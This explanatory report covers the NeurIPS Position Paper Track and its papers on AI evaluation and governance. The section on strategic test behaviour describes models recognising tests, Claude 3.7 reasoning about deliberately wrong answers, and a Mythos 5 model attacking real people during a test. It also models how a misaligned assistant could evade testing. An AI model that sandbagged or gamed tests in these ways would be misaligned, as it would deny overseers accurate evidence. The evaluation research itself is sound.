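# The NeurIPS Position Paper Track and Its Arguments on AI Safety and Governance

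## What is the NeurIPS Position Paper Track, and how does it choose papers?

The NeurIPS Position Paper Track is part of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest yearly machine learning conferences. It publishes papers that argue for a view about what should be done, while most NeurIPS papers report new results. Authors have used the track to argue about how researchers should test AI systems, what governments should ask of the companies that build them, and how the field should run its own research. NeurIPS opened the track in 2025, a year after the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened a similar one, and ran it again in 2026. Other researchers review the papers, and accepted papers appear in the conference proceedings with the technical work.

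Conferences matter in machine learning as much as journals do in most other sciences. Researchers submit full papers, the organizers decide within a few months, and an acceptance at NeurIPS or ICML counts for a lot when universities and companies hire. Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). What such a conference agrees to review also affects what people write. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, point out that a junior researcher who proposes a direction nobody has pursued risks looking speculative to hiring, grant and tenure committees. They also think that newcomers learn what a position paper is from the examples they see. They tested neither explanation, but both help show why an official place for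 arguments might matter.

NeurIPS divides its program into tracks, each with its own call for papers, chairs, reviewers and criteria. The main track, for original research, is by far the largest. A smaller one takes datasets and benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. In every track, the chairs screen submissions first and can reject a paper before any reviewer reads it (a desk rejection). Several reviewers then assess each remaining paper. Reviewing is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Authors can normally answer the reviewers in writing before the decision, in what is called a rebuttal. An area chair oversees the reviews for a group of papers and recommends acceptance or rejection in a short summary called the meta-review.

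### From ICML to NeurIPS

Kiri Wagstaff chaired the ICML track and announced it on December 20, 2023, with a deadline of February 1. In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, Wagstaff (2023) asked for papers that would start productive and civil discussion on timely topics, and suggested subjects including copyright in training data, open-source versus closed-source models, and the concerns of both the AI ethics and AI safety communities. She posted the review criteria on January 10, about three weeks before the deadline. ICML accepted 75 position papers in 2024. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists more than 2,600 accepted papers in the main track, an acceptance rate of 27.5%, but doesn't include the number of position papers submitted, so it is unclear how selective the first ICML track was.

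NeurIPS followed with its own track in 2025. The chairs, Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), announced it in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*. People were quickly putting machine-learning methods to use, sometimes in high-stakes settings, and the chairs wanted the researchers who design those methods to help work out the consequences. They asked what the field gets right and wrong, how its work could do good or harm in government, the military, medicine or law, and which open problems deserve more or less attention. They also included these papers in the ordinary program of talks and posters so that people who came for technical work would come across them.

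A few months later, in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, co-chairs Barbara Engelhardt and Katherine Gorman (2025) credited Wagstaff's team but said they wanted the two conferences' tracks to be distinct. The NeurIPS call nevertheless repeats ICML's 2025 wording almost sentence for sentence, including the remark that controversial topics are welcome. The tracks differed mainly in how the NeurIPS chairs ran the reviewing and in how few papers they accepted.

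### The criteria of 2025 and 2026

For its first year NeurIPS gave reviewers seven criteria:

1. **Position.** The paper takes a clear position on a machine-learning topic. It might argue for or against a research direction, propose a policy, or recommend a change in how the field evaluates research.
2. **Support.** Clear reasoning backs the position, with evidence where appropriate.
3. **Significance.** The topic is important, for instance because of its scope, timeliness, risks or benefits.
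4. **Discussion potential.** The topic is likely to inspire constructive discussion among people at NeurIPS.
5. **Alternative views.** Where relevant, the paper describes and answers at least one opposing position that someone could seriously hold.
6. **Communication quality.** The writing is clear and the organization good.
7. **Context.** The paper discusses and cites the literature and events that bear on the position.

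Wagstaff's original list for ICML had the same headings except for alternative views. Under discussion potential, both lists include the rule that a reviewer need not agree with the position. A reviewer who thinks that governments should not license AI models is still supposed to recommend a good paper in favor of licensing. The chairs repeated the point at the start of the call, saying they would judge papers mainly on whether a compelling position deserved more exposure. This is hard for reviewers because people tend to find arguments for their own side more compelling, and no experiment can settle whether a topic will inspire useful discussion. Engelhardt and Gorman acknowledged that the criteria were more subjective than the community was used to, and said they were considering a public appeals process.

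The format rules were stricter than the criteria. Papers were limited to nine pages and had to state their position in the title, in the abstract, and in bold type in the introduction. In a joking example, the call accepts the title "Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning" but rejects "Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning", because only the first states a position.

Three invented titles illustrate the border between this track and the main one. "Machine-Learning Papers Should Report the Electricity Used in Training" would fit the position track because it recommends a practice and a sensible person could object that the reporting isn't worth the effort. "A More Accurate Meter for the Electricity Used in Training" would belong in the main track because it reports a result. "Researchers Should Measure Training Electricity With Our Meter" would be harder to place, because it is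 phrased as a position but uses test results as its evidence. Engelhardt and Gorman received many papers of this last kind in 2025, which they called "semi-technical". They desk-rejected them, saying that technical reviewers were better placed to judge them.

By then, those authors could no longer submit to the main track that year, because NeurIPS (2025) had set the main deadline at May 15 and the position deadline at May 22.

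In its 2026 call, NeurIPS instead asks for novelty, rigor and significance, as in its other tracks, but allows more kinds of method: reasoning, experiments, analysis of the literature, or methods borrowed from other disciplines. Authors should be able to sum up their central claim in fewer than three sentences. They must argue that their topic is of current interest and cannot assume that readers know the background. Claims about machine-learning systems need a basis in technical research, and the chairs added that the urgency of a position does not excuse a weak argument for it. The chairs excluded literature reviews and any paper that clearly fits another track. Every author had to explain in up to 250 words why the paper suited this track, and papers could not switch tracks after submission.

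The 2026 call still includes discussion as an aim, but a lesser one. *What's new for the Position Paper Track at NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) explains that how well authors argue will now count for more, and that being likely to stir up discussion will no longer be enough. The chairs removed the sentence telling reviewers that they need not agree, and wrote instead that the track aims at pluralism and that papers should invite refutation. A section on opposing views was a review criterion in 2025, but authors now "are encouraged (but not required)" to include one.

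Yang and colleagues doubt that the newer wording helps reviewers enough. Reviewers can check whether a criticism of an existing benchmark holds up, but it is much harder to check whether the field should take up a new direction, and the call does not define rigor for such claims. Yang and colleagues expect reviewers to rely on the kind of rigor they can see, and authors to notice. This seems a fair worry, although the 2026 text is more definite than the seven criteria were. Reviewers can at least object that a claim about how AI systems behave has no technical research behind it. But the call does not help them choose between a rigorous argument about a small matter and a less rigorous one about a large matter.

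### How many papers got in

Authors submitted 657 papers to the 2025 track, which closed on May 22. The chairs desk-rejected 140 (21%). Besides semi-technical papers, they rejected papers whose argument they had trouble following, papers in the wrong format, and papers whose title did not match the argument. They screened by hand, without AI tools, sometimes with three people on one paper, and went through every desk-rejected paper a second time. The rejection notices were very short. Engelhardt and Gorman apologized for this, wrote to authors individually to explain, and, after what they called intense internal debate, let a few of the papers through to review.

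Subtracting 140 from the 657 submissions leaves 517. After withdrawals, 496 papers went forward for full consideration, and the chairs accepted 40, or 8% of the papers fully considered and 6% of those submitted. The chairs also give the 8% figure in *Reflecting on the Inaugural NeurIPS Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2025), but put initial submissions at "nearly 700". The earlier count of 657 is more exact, and using 700 instead would lower the share of submissions accepted only slightly, to just under 6%.

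The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in the same year, or 24.52%. A position paper was between a quarter and a third as likely to be accepted as a main-track paper, depending on whether one counts the desk rejections.

The public record makes the track's acceptance rate look much higher than it was. On OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for reviewing, Yang and colleagues found 95 reviewed position papers from the 2025 track, of which 40 (42%) were accepted and 55 rejected. Desk-rejected papers and rejected papers that their authors withdrew are not public, so most rejections are missing from these counts. The three researchers warn against treating 42% as the acceptance rate, and the same caution applies to any claim about what reviewers in 2025 preferred.

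The chairs' reason for accepting so few papers had little to do with quality. They regarded 2025 as a pilot and wanted to give each accepted author more attention than a conference usually can, with new presentation formats and advice on communicating their message. The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists two panels for the track. The chairs thought that giving a few papers wide visibility would better encourage public discussion. They told rejected authors with high scores that they were "in good company", and said that some papers of high technical merit were rejected because they required specialist knowledge or focused too much on methods.

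The main track's chairs reported that they ended up comfortably below the venue's capacity and that space played a negligible role compared with scientific merit. In the position track, the organizers' plan for presenting papers limited how many were accepted, so a rejection there in 2025 is weak evidence that a paper was bad.

Authors complained that accepting so few papers made the track exclusive and narrowed the range of viewpoints, even though it was meant to open up discussion. Some also perceived a bias against technical topics. The chairs stood by their choice for the pilot year but recommended that NeurIPS give future tracks the resources to accept a larger share of submissions.

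### A review without a rebuttal

In 2025, the track experimented with dropping the rebuttal. In NeurIPS's *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025), the chairs reasoned that authors mostly use rebuttals to clear up misunderstandings about experiments, which reviewers would not be evaluating in position papers. They thought arguments over substance would be more useful in public, on OpenReview or wherever authors liked, than in a private exchange with three reviewers. Authors would instead fill in a survey about the quality of their reviews and could flag suspected misconduct for the chairs to adjudicate.

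After the decisions, the chairs said they had also hoped for more civil exchanges, and they cited research suggesting that rebuttals can be biased and can expose reviewers to bullying by authors. Experience in the main track lends this some support. The chairs there noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end the back-and-forth with authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair.

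The claim about experiments is weaker. Yang and colleagues used a language model to classify the 191 position papers from 2025 that they could find at NeurIPS and ICML, and it labeled 88 of them (46%) as presenting a measurement study. Reviewers could misunderstand the data and methods in those papers. A reviewer can also misread a purely verbal argument, and an author who sees this happen will want to tell the reviewer. The survey partly filled the gap by letting authors describe how they would revise the paper in response to the reviews. The chairs said that they read these answers carefully and weighed them in the final decisions. But authors missed having a discussion with the reviewers, which the survey did not provide.

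About 35% of reviewers were then unresponsive, by the chairs' later count. The chairs had promised every paper at least three reviews, so they had to recruit many emergency reviewers. They blamed the unfamiliar format, reviewers' uncertainty about what was expected of them, and their own failure to plan for so many dropouts.

Decisions were late as a result. The decision date in the call was September 25, and the chairs had at one point announced September 18. They later admitted that they had not kept to their original timetable. The delay mattered because machine-learning researchers submit rejected papers straight to the next conference, and it ran into other conferences' deadlines. The chairs expected this and emailed authors to suggest that they prepare their papers for resubmission elsewhere before hearing the result, but some still missed those deadlines.

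### What changed in 2026

Most of the fixes made the track more like the rest of NeurIPS. The 2026 timetable restored the discussion between authors and reviewers, which was to run from July 27 to August 3, after reviews went out on July 22. Reviewers and area chairs would then confer for a week. Submissions were due on May 6, about two weeks earlier than in 2025, and decisions were due on September 24.

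The chairs also stopped recruiting reviewers separately and now draw on a pool shared with the other tracks, which should bring in more technical expertise and spare people from a full load of reviews in two tracks at once. If someone is late with reviews for the position track, the chairs can withhold the reviews of that person's own papers, including papers in the main track. Koniusz, Chen and colleagues (2025), who chaired the main track and the datasets and benchmarks track, set out this policy in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, and the position track joined a year later. Gross negligence can also harm a reviewer's co-authors. In 2025 the main-track chairs reversed their decisions on 11 papers for that reason. Because the penalty can affect main-track papers, where most researchers have most at stake, it is probably a stronger incentive than anything the position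 track could have offered alone.

The chairs promised to work toward common acceptance practices and more consistent acceptance rates across tracks, which amounts to giving up the pilot year's approach of selecting and showcasing a small number of papers.

*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that the track received 969 submissions, almost 50% more than the year before, despite the poor experience of 2025. The new chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rügamer, desk-rejected 178 of them for AI-written text.

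NeurIPS does not appear to have announced how many of the 969 submissions it accepted. Its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026) reported 19 tutorials chosen from 62 proposals and 88 papers in a new journal track, and *MLRC 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) announced 16 papers from a challenge on reproducing earlier results, but neither post gives a figure for position papers. At the main track's 2025 acceptance rate, 969 submissions would yield about 240 accepted papers, six times as many as in the pilot year.

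## What did its papers argue about testing AI systems and making them safe?

Judging by their titles, about 12 of the 40 papers the track accepted in 2025 are mainly about law, policy or who gains economically from AI. Seven are about evaluation (how people test AI systems or measure progress), four about privacy, four about how the field conducts and reports research, and three about safety or alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend). The other ten cover technical and scientific subjects such as world models and machine learning in biology. The titles come from the reference list of Yang and colleagues, and the count is rough because some papers fit two groups. For example, a paper on monitoring medical AI after its release concerns evaluation but also recommends a standard for health care.

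Most of the track's safety papers are about whether people can trust the tests of AI systems. Four papers give different reasons for doubt: researchers compare numbers that measure different things, the grader makes mistakes, the model has already seen the questions, or the model can tell that it is taking a test. No title is mainly about catastrophic risk or people losing control of AI. The closest are about military AI, robots, and AI systems that reason strategically about tests.

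### Comparing attack success rates

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave. Researchers use the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful, to claim that one system is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that these rates often don't support such claims. To support them, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each test must measure what its makers say it measures (measurement validity). Medical researchers wouldn't compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, but red teamers make comparisons of this kind fairly often.

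Suppose each attempt to make a system misbehave has a 5% chance of success. If a tester makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Two companies could therefore correctly report different figures for the same system, one giving the 5% success rate per attempt and the other the 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues pointed to a published comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one, on the same model. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is better.

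Two systems with the same single-try rate can differ over repeated tries. If one system gives in 5% of the time whatever the request, and another always gives in to one request in 20 and never to the rest, both have a single-try rate of 5%. With 50 tries per request, the first gives in at least once on 92% of requests, and the second still on only 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their experiments, where some settings barely changed a model's average single-try rate but greatly raised its best-of-49 rate. They also sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any attack, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 attack methods had scored 88% on that model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but some of the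 apparent power of these methods seems to come from having many tries.

A safety test can be invalid because of the requests it uses. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate companies' usage policies, and by their count the models complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Many of the requests turned out to be harmless, such as one asking how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

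It can also fail because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt worked. On average, for single tries,

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate)).

A judge that is right 80% of the time on each of two equally safe systems can still make one look worse than the other. For example, two systems might both misbehave in 50% of cases. If the judge catches 76% of the first system's misbehavior and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second system's misbehavior and wrongly flags 30% of its safe responses, the measured rate is 60%, which is 14 points higher. Something similar has happened in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely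 happened with other models.

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behavior, since that doesn't require a rate. They ask everyone else to state exactly what the rate counts and to report the judge's errors separately for each system. Counting those errors is hard because it requires first deciding which responses count as misbehavior, and people disagree about hate speech or political content. A flawed comparison can still reach the right conclusion. If one system gives in to 2% of requests and another to 90% in otherwise similar tests, a judge that makes more errors on one system than the other probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The argument matters most when the gap is small or the number of tries differs.

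### Language models as graders

Researchers now often use large language models (LLMs) as judges to grade summaries, label data, produce feedback for training and screen what chatbots tell their users. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field adopted LLM judges before checking them properly. It identifies four assumptions behind the practice: that LLM judges can stand in for people, are capable graders, can work at a large scale and save money.

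Researchers usually support the first assumption by showing that the model's grades correlate with human grades. This correlation is useful evidence only if the human grades are good and both graders are doing the same task. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how three papers used SummEval, a standard collection of graded summaries. The original human graders had rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. The three papers had models grade summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales that included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. One paper gave no definition of fluency, and another confused a lack of fluency with disfluency, a speech disorder. These differences make a correlation between the human and model grades hard to interpret.

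The evidence against the second assumption is more direct. Hu and colleagues found that LLM judges often apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. Other studies found that the order or length of the answers affects the grade. Eiras and colleagues found that small changes to harmful text could make safety judges classify up to 100% of it as harmless. That is a worst case under deliberate manipulation, but safety judges have to withstand such manipulation.

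When discussing scale, Chehbouni and colleagues worry that developers use related models to write training data and to grade the results. LLM judges tend to favor answers from their own model family, so a higher score may partly reflect that bias. The researchers agree that LLM judges are generally cheaper than people, but they compare them to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Researchers once praised Mechanical Turk for the same reasons, and its data quality later declined. Chehbouni and colleagues also count costs to other people, including lost income for those who used to do the grading.

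They do see uses for LLM judges, such as sparing people from reading traumatic material, and recommend choosing and checking a judge for each task. But the alternative is usually a human grader, and their own evidence includes the poor record of human grading. They don't compare the two on the same task, so they give good reasons to check LLM judges but don't show that people would do better.

Later work has begun to do some of this checking. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures the validity as well as the consistency of eight LLM judges, using 894 comparisons from one dataset and 1,997 from another. However, it still measures validity by agreement with existing labels and preferences, the standard that Chehbouni and colleagues question.

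### Benchmarks as secret exams

Better grading would not help much if the model had already seen the answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include public benchmarks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which GPT-4 correctly filled in hidden parts of questions from MMLU, a well-known exam for language models, 57% of the time. The paper adds that companies can choose to report only their best results and that the choice of questions can favor some models. *Humanity's Last Exam*, for instance, kept questions that five particular models had failed, which put those five at a disadvantage against any newer model.

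Wohnig and colleagues want AI testing to work more like a supervised exam such as the SAT, and they built a prototype called PeerBench. A contributor writes a secret test and a program to score it, then registers a cryptographic fingerprint of both so that nobody can change them later. The server runs the test once on every registered model. At least three reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2. This rating determines 70% of the test's weight in the rankings, and the contributor's reputation determines the other 30%. Old tests are retired and published with the models' answers so that anyone can check them. In the full design, contributors and reviewers also put down a deposit that they lose for misconduct.

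They answer four objections:

- **Open benchmarks help researchers find and fix errors.** Retired tests would remain available for practice.
- **Secret tests could be biased.** A rotating board from several institutions would oversee them, and statistics on their content would be public.
- **Exams cost money.** A neutral body could run them with fees and public funding.
- **Slower feedback could slow research.** Wohnig and colleagues accept this as the price of more reliable scores.

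Timing is a harder problem, because both ways of scheduling the tests have drawbacks. If all models take a test at once, the questions are new to all of them, but developers have to wait, and scores from different sittings are hard to compare. If each model is scored as soon as it arrives, its developer may already have seen the questions when an older model took the test. The PeerBench prototype favors immediate scoring. It also sends questions to models through connections that the developers provide, although Wohnig and colleagues' own principles call for a sealed environment. For now, then, it lacks much of the supervision that made the comparison to an exam attractive. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks and expect scores to become fair as older tests are retired.

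PeerBench's incentives for reviewers also look doubtful. It ranks reviewers by how closely their ratings match the consensus, so a reviewer who alone notices that a popular test is bad would lose standing for rating it low. This matters because keeping a test secret only stops models from memorizing it, and the platform depends on reviewers to notice when a test measures the wrong thing.

### When the system knows it is a test

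A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, even if it hasn't seen the questions before. All safety testing assumes that a system's behavior in a test is informative about its behavior in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption fails if a system can distinguish testing from use and has some reason to act differently. The paper expects AI systems to get better at making this distinction and at adapting their behavior to it, and concludes that tests that ignore this possibility will become uninformative. A system can behave this way without being conscious or wanting anything. Volkswagen engineers, for example, programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cut their emissions only during the tests.

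Their evidence in 2025 was suggestive. In one experiment, digital organisms evolved to reproduce slowly only while researchers were measuring them. In a biology test, Claude 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, produced reasoning about deliberately giving wrong answers because a high score would prevent its release. It then reasoned that this might be a test of honesty and submitted the correct answers.

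Kovařík and colleagues also recommend using game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to check safety arguments. In their main example, a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a coding assistant is misaligned and would prefer to write insecure code. The company tests the assistant 1,000 times, then uses it 10,000 times if it never catches the assistant writing such code on purpose.

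If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at random 1% of the time, it would almost never pass 1,000 tests in a row. A clean record would therefore cut the odds that an assistant was misaligned from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could always recognize a test, it would pass every one and misbehave afterward, so the company would learn nothing from the tests.

If the assistant cannot tell tests from real use, the result lies in between. It has to misbehave with the same probability p everywhere. If it gains one point for each piece of insecure code after release and nothing otherwise, its expected score is (1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p, which is highest at p = 1/1001. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about ten insecure pieces of code in 10,000 uses. A clean record would lower the company's estimate of the chance of misalignment from 50% to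 about 27%. Testing here catches some misaligned systems and limits how often the others misbehave.

An assistant may also have only partial clues about whether it is being tested. If real use often contains a clue that never appears in tests, a misaligned assistant can behave well until it sees one, and running more tests will not catch it. If the clues appear mainly in tests, an assistant that takes the absence of one as a sign of real use may misbehave during a test and get caught. What the tests leave out can therefore matter more than how many there are. Kovařík and colleagues warn that these are toy models, and that a company cannot make harm as small as it likes by adding tests, because an AI system may find kinds of harm that the testers don't recognize.

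Kovařík and colleagues argue against waiting for more evidence, since successful deception might go unnoticed and solutions take time. They say that people who expect developers to make tests perfectly realistic, or to detect scheming by examining a model's internal workings, are betting on methods that nobody has yet shown to work. They consider the evidence inconclusive for the opposite worry, that testing will fail for very advanced AI anyway and give people false confidence.

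A better objection is that a model may recognize a test without acting on it. The models in the example calculate the best way to reach a fixed goal, and real language models may not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of test awareness they measured.

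But models may also recognize a test without stating it. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that included readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, a model acting as judge linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the audited model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The 43% figure is also subject to the problems with model judges that Chehbouni and colleagues describe.

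The direction matters because a model that thinks it is being tested may behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. This may have happened in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

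AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Kovařík and colleagues were right that test awareness would become a practical problem for evaluators. One outside evaluator has already declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognize the test. There is less evidence for the kind of system in Kovařík and colleagues' examples, which behaves well in tests in order to misbehave later.

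### Wider standards for safety research

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, by Shen, Knearem and colleagues, argues that alignment should run in both directions, meaning that developers should fit AI systems to people and that people also need help understanding and adapting to the systems. Testers would then have to study users as well as models, because an attack success rate or a benchmark score describes only the model and would not reveal that users trust it too much.

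In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues argue that the field should adopt a broader idea of rigor that draws on responsible AI, the study of how AI systems affect people and how to build them carefully. Their idea has six parts, one of which concerns how researchers report their work.

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check, because companies publish scores but withhold the test questions or grading rules. The paper is a preprint, and its acceptance at NeurIPS is unconfirmed. The proposed standards would apply to papers asserting that an advanced model is safe enough to release. Each such paper would have to list its safety claims and the evidence needed to evaluate them. Its authors would normally publish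 that evidence, or show it to a confidential panel if publication were dangerous. If even a panel could not see the evidence for a claim, the paper could mention the claim as background but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

This would let outsiders catch errors and selective reporting, but it would not make a bad test valid. A team that repeated a red-teaming exercise with the same harmless requests and the same uneven judge would get roughly the same misleading rate. Publishing the requests and the judge's instructions would at least let others see why the rate was misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues could do so with the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had published.

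## What did its papers ask of governments, companies and the field?

Doubts about AI tests become a legal problem once laws rely on those tests. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their riskiest general-purpose models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which methods those are. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that the conference should help settle such questions. Other papers in the track call on governments to make companies publish smaller versions of their models, to restrict military AI, or to expect less of methods for deleting information from a model.

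### A climate panel for AI

Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, gathering it, and agreeing on what it shows. Researchers at NeurIPS already produce evidence. The International Scientific Report on AI, which 96 experts wrote with the backing of 30 countries, gathers it. Bommasani knows of no established body for agreeing on what the evidence shows.

The model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organizations nominate scientists, and a bureau of experts chooses authors for their expertise and to balance regions, disciplines and institutions. The authors decide by consensus. Where they cannot agree, they state the uncertainty in fixed terms tied to probabilities, and they can record their dissent. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can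 veto any change that misstates the science.

Under one proposal, NeurIPS would start with three low-cost trials. A standing working group would meet during the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A track run for one year would invite surveys of scientists' views and analyses of conflicting evidence. The main program would include debates, with surveys of the community before and after the conference.

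One topic Bommasani suggests is the threshold at which a law should apply to a model. A former US executive order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some researchers support thresholds based on computing power, some think it is a poor guide to risk, and others would combine it with other measures. Computing power is easy to measure, but data on how people use a model may reveal more about risk, though they are harder to get.

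Many NeurIPS members may feel that policy is not the conference's business. Bommasani replies that peer review already builds scientific consensus, that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy, and that its scope has always grown. These replies show that NeurIPS may discuss policy, but not that governments would listen. Bommasani attributes much of the IPCC's credibility to governments' role in choosing experts and setting the scope. Governments have no such role at NeurIPS, which depends heavily on money from the AI industry. Bommasani thinks rules like those for conflicts of interest in peer review could manage the problem of industry funding. But those rules mostly deal with one reviewer's ties to one author, while here a whole industry has a stake in the conclusions.

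The other objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to replace all human labor by 2027, while others consider it an important but normal technology. Bommasani points out that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people with opposite views of the risks can still agree on the need for better measurements. The argument is plausible for questions like which tests to trust, but less convincing for extreme risks, where Bommasani acknowledges that experts disagree most. Critics say the IPCC's search for consensus has led it to play down extreme outcomes, and an AI panel might have the same weakness.

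### Small public relatives of large models

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law that would let outsiders study the most capable models indirectly. For each such model, the company would have to release a small "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The company would train the analog on the same data, then teach it to imitate the large model, a step known as distillation. Anyone could download the analog starting one to three months after the large model's release. Participation would be voluntary in the first year. After that, regulators could fine companies that refused or suspend their future releases.

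The proposal depends on whether a remedy found in the small model also works in the large one. The best evidence concerns steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that push its behavior in a chosen direction. Oozeer, one of the paper's four authors, and other colleagues had earlier studied models with a planted backdoor, in which a trigger set off harmful behavior. They found a vector that suppressed this behavior in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and translated it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion. In the larger models, the trigger went from working almost every time to working less than 5% of the time. Lee and colleagues moved other vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model.

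In these experiments the large model was at most eight times the size of the small one, but under the proposed law it would be 20 to 200 times as large. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behavior may appear only in the largest models, and an analog might, for instance, be much worse at recognizing a safety test. Translating a vector also requires access to the internals of both models, so outsiders could discover a remedy but only the company could install it.

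Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost at $92,759 for an analog with 8 billion parameters, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. This is probably too low. The computing needed for training grows roughly with

number of parameters × amount of training data,

so an analog with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters, trained on all the same data, would need about 0.5% to 5% of the computing. If the large model cost $100 million to train, that comes to between $500,000 and $5 million. Upadhyay and colleagues answer that the analog can share data preparation and other infrastructure with the large model, but sharing these does not reduce the computing itself. Even so, a company that can pay for the large model can pay for the small one.

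Misuse is a harder problem. Companies would have to check the analog's security before release, and regulators could recommend filters on its outputs, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filters. If remedies carry over from small models to large ones, attacks may too, so better evidence for the proposal would also strengthen the objection about misuse.

Upadhyay and colleagues compare their plan to rules that require drug companies to disclose what generic manufacturers need. But generics come out after the patent expires, while an analog would come out within three months. They also cite more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used Meta's openly available Llama models for safety research. Since researchers can already download such models, the case for a law depends on how much more they would learn from an analog of a closed model.

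### Two answers on military AI

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) proposes banning generative AI from controlling or guiding any weapon, even under human supervision. The ban would last until developers can predict hallucinations (fabricated outputs) and have physical ranges for testing their systems.

Cummings shows how hard such decisions are with a case from the 1991 Gulf War. US forces bombed an Iraqi plant that had a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk factory. The United States said that the plant made biological weapons, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. Whoever decides on such a strike has to consider the plant's history and the chance of deception, with little time and poor information. Cummings argues that generative AI cannot reason under this kind of uncertainty and that its hallucinations add to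 the uncertainty. Human supervisors would not solve the problem, because people under time pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation.

Cummings cites a study in which GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts, but newer models are far better at planning and reasoning. Cummings also cites US crash reports for self-driving cars, in which braking for objects that did not exist caused about twice as many crashes as missing real ones. That comparison doesn't show whether human drivers would have done better. The argument about prediction is stronger, because a system that rarely makes mistakes can still be too dangerous to use in a weapon if nobody knows when it will make one.

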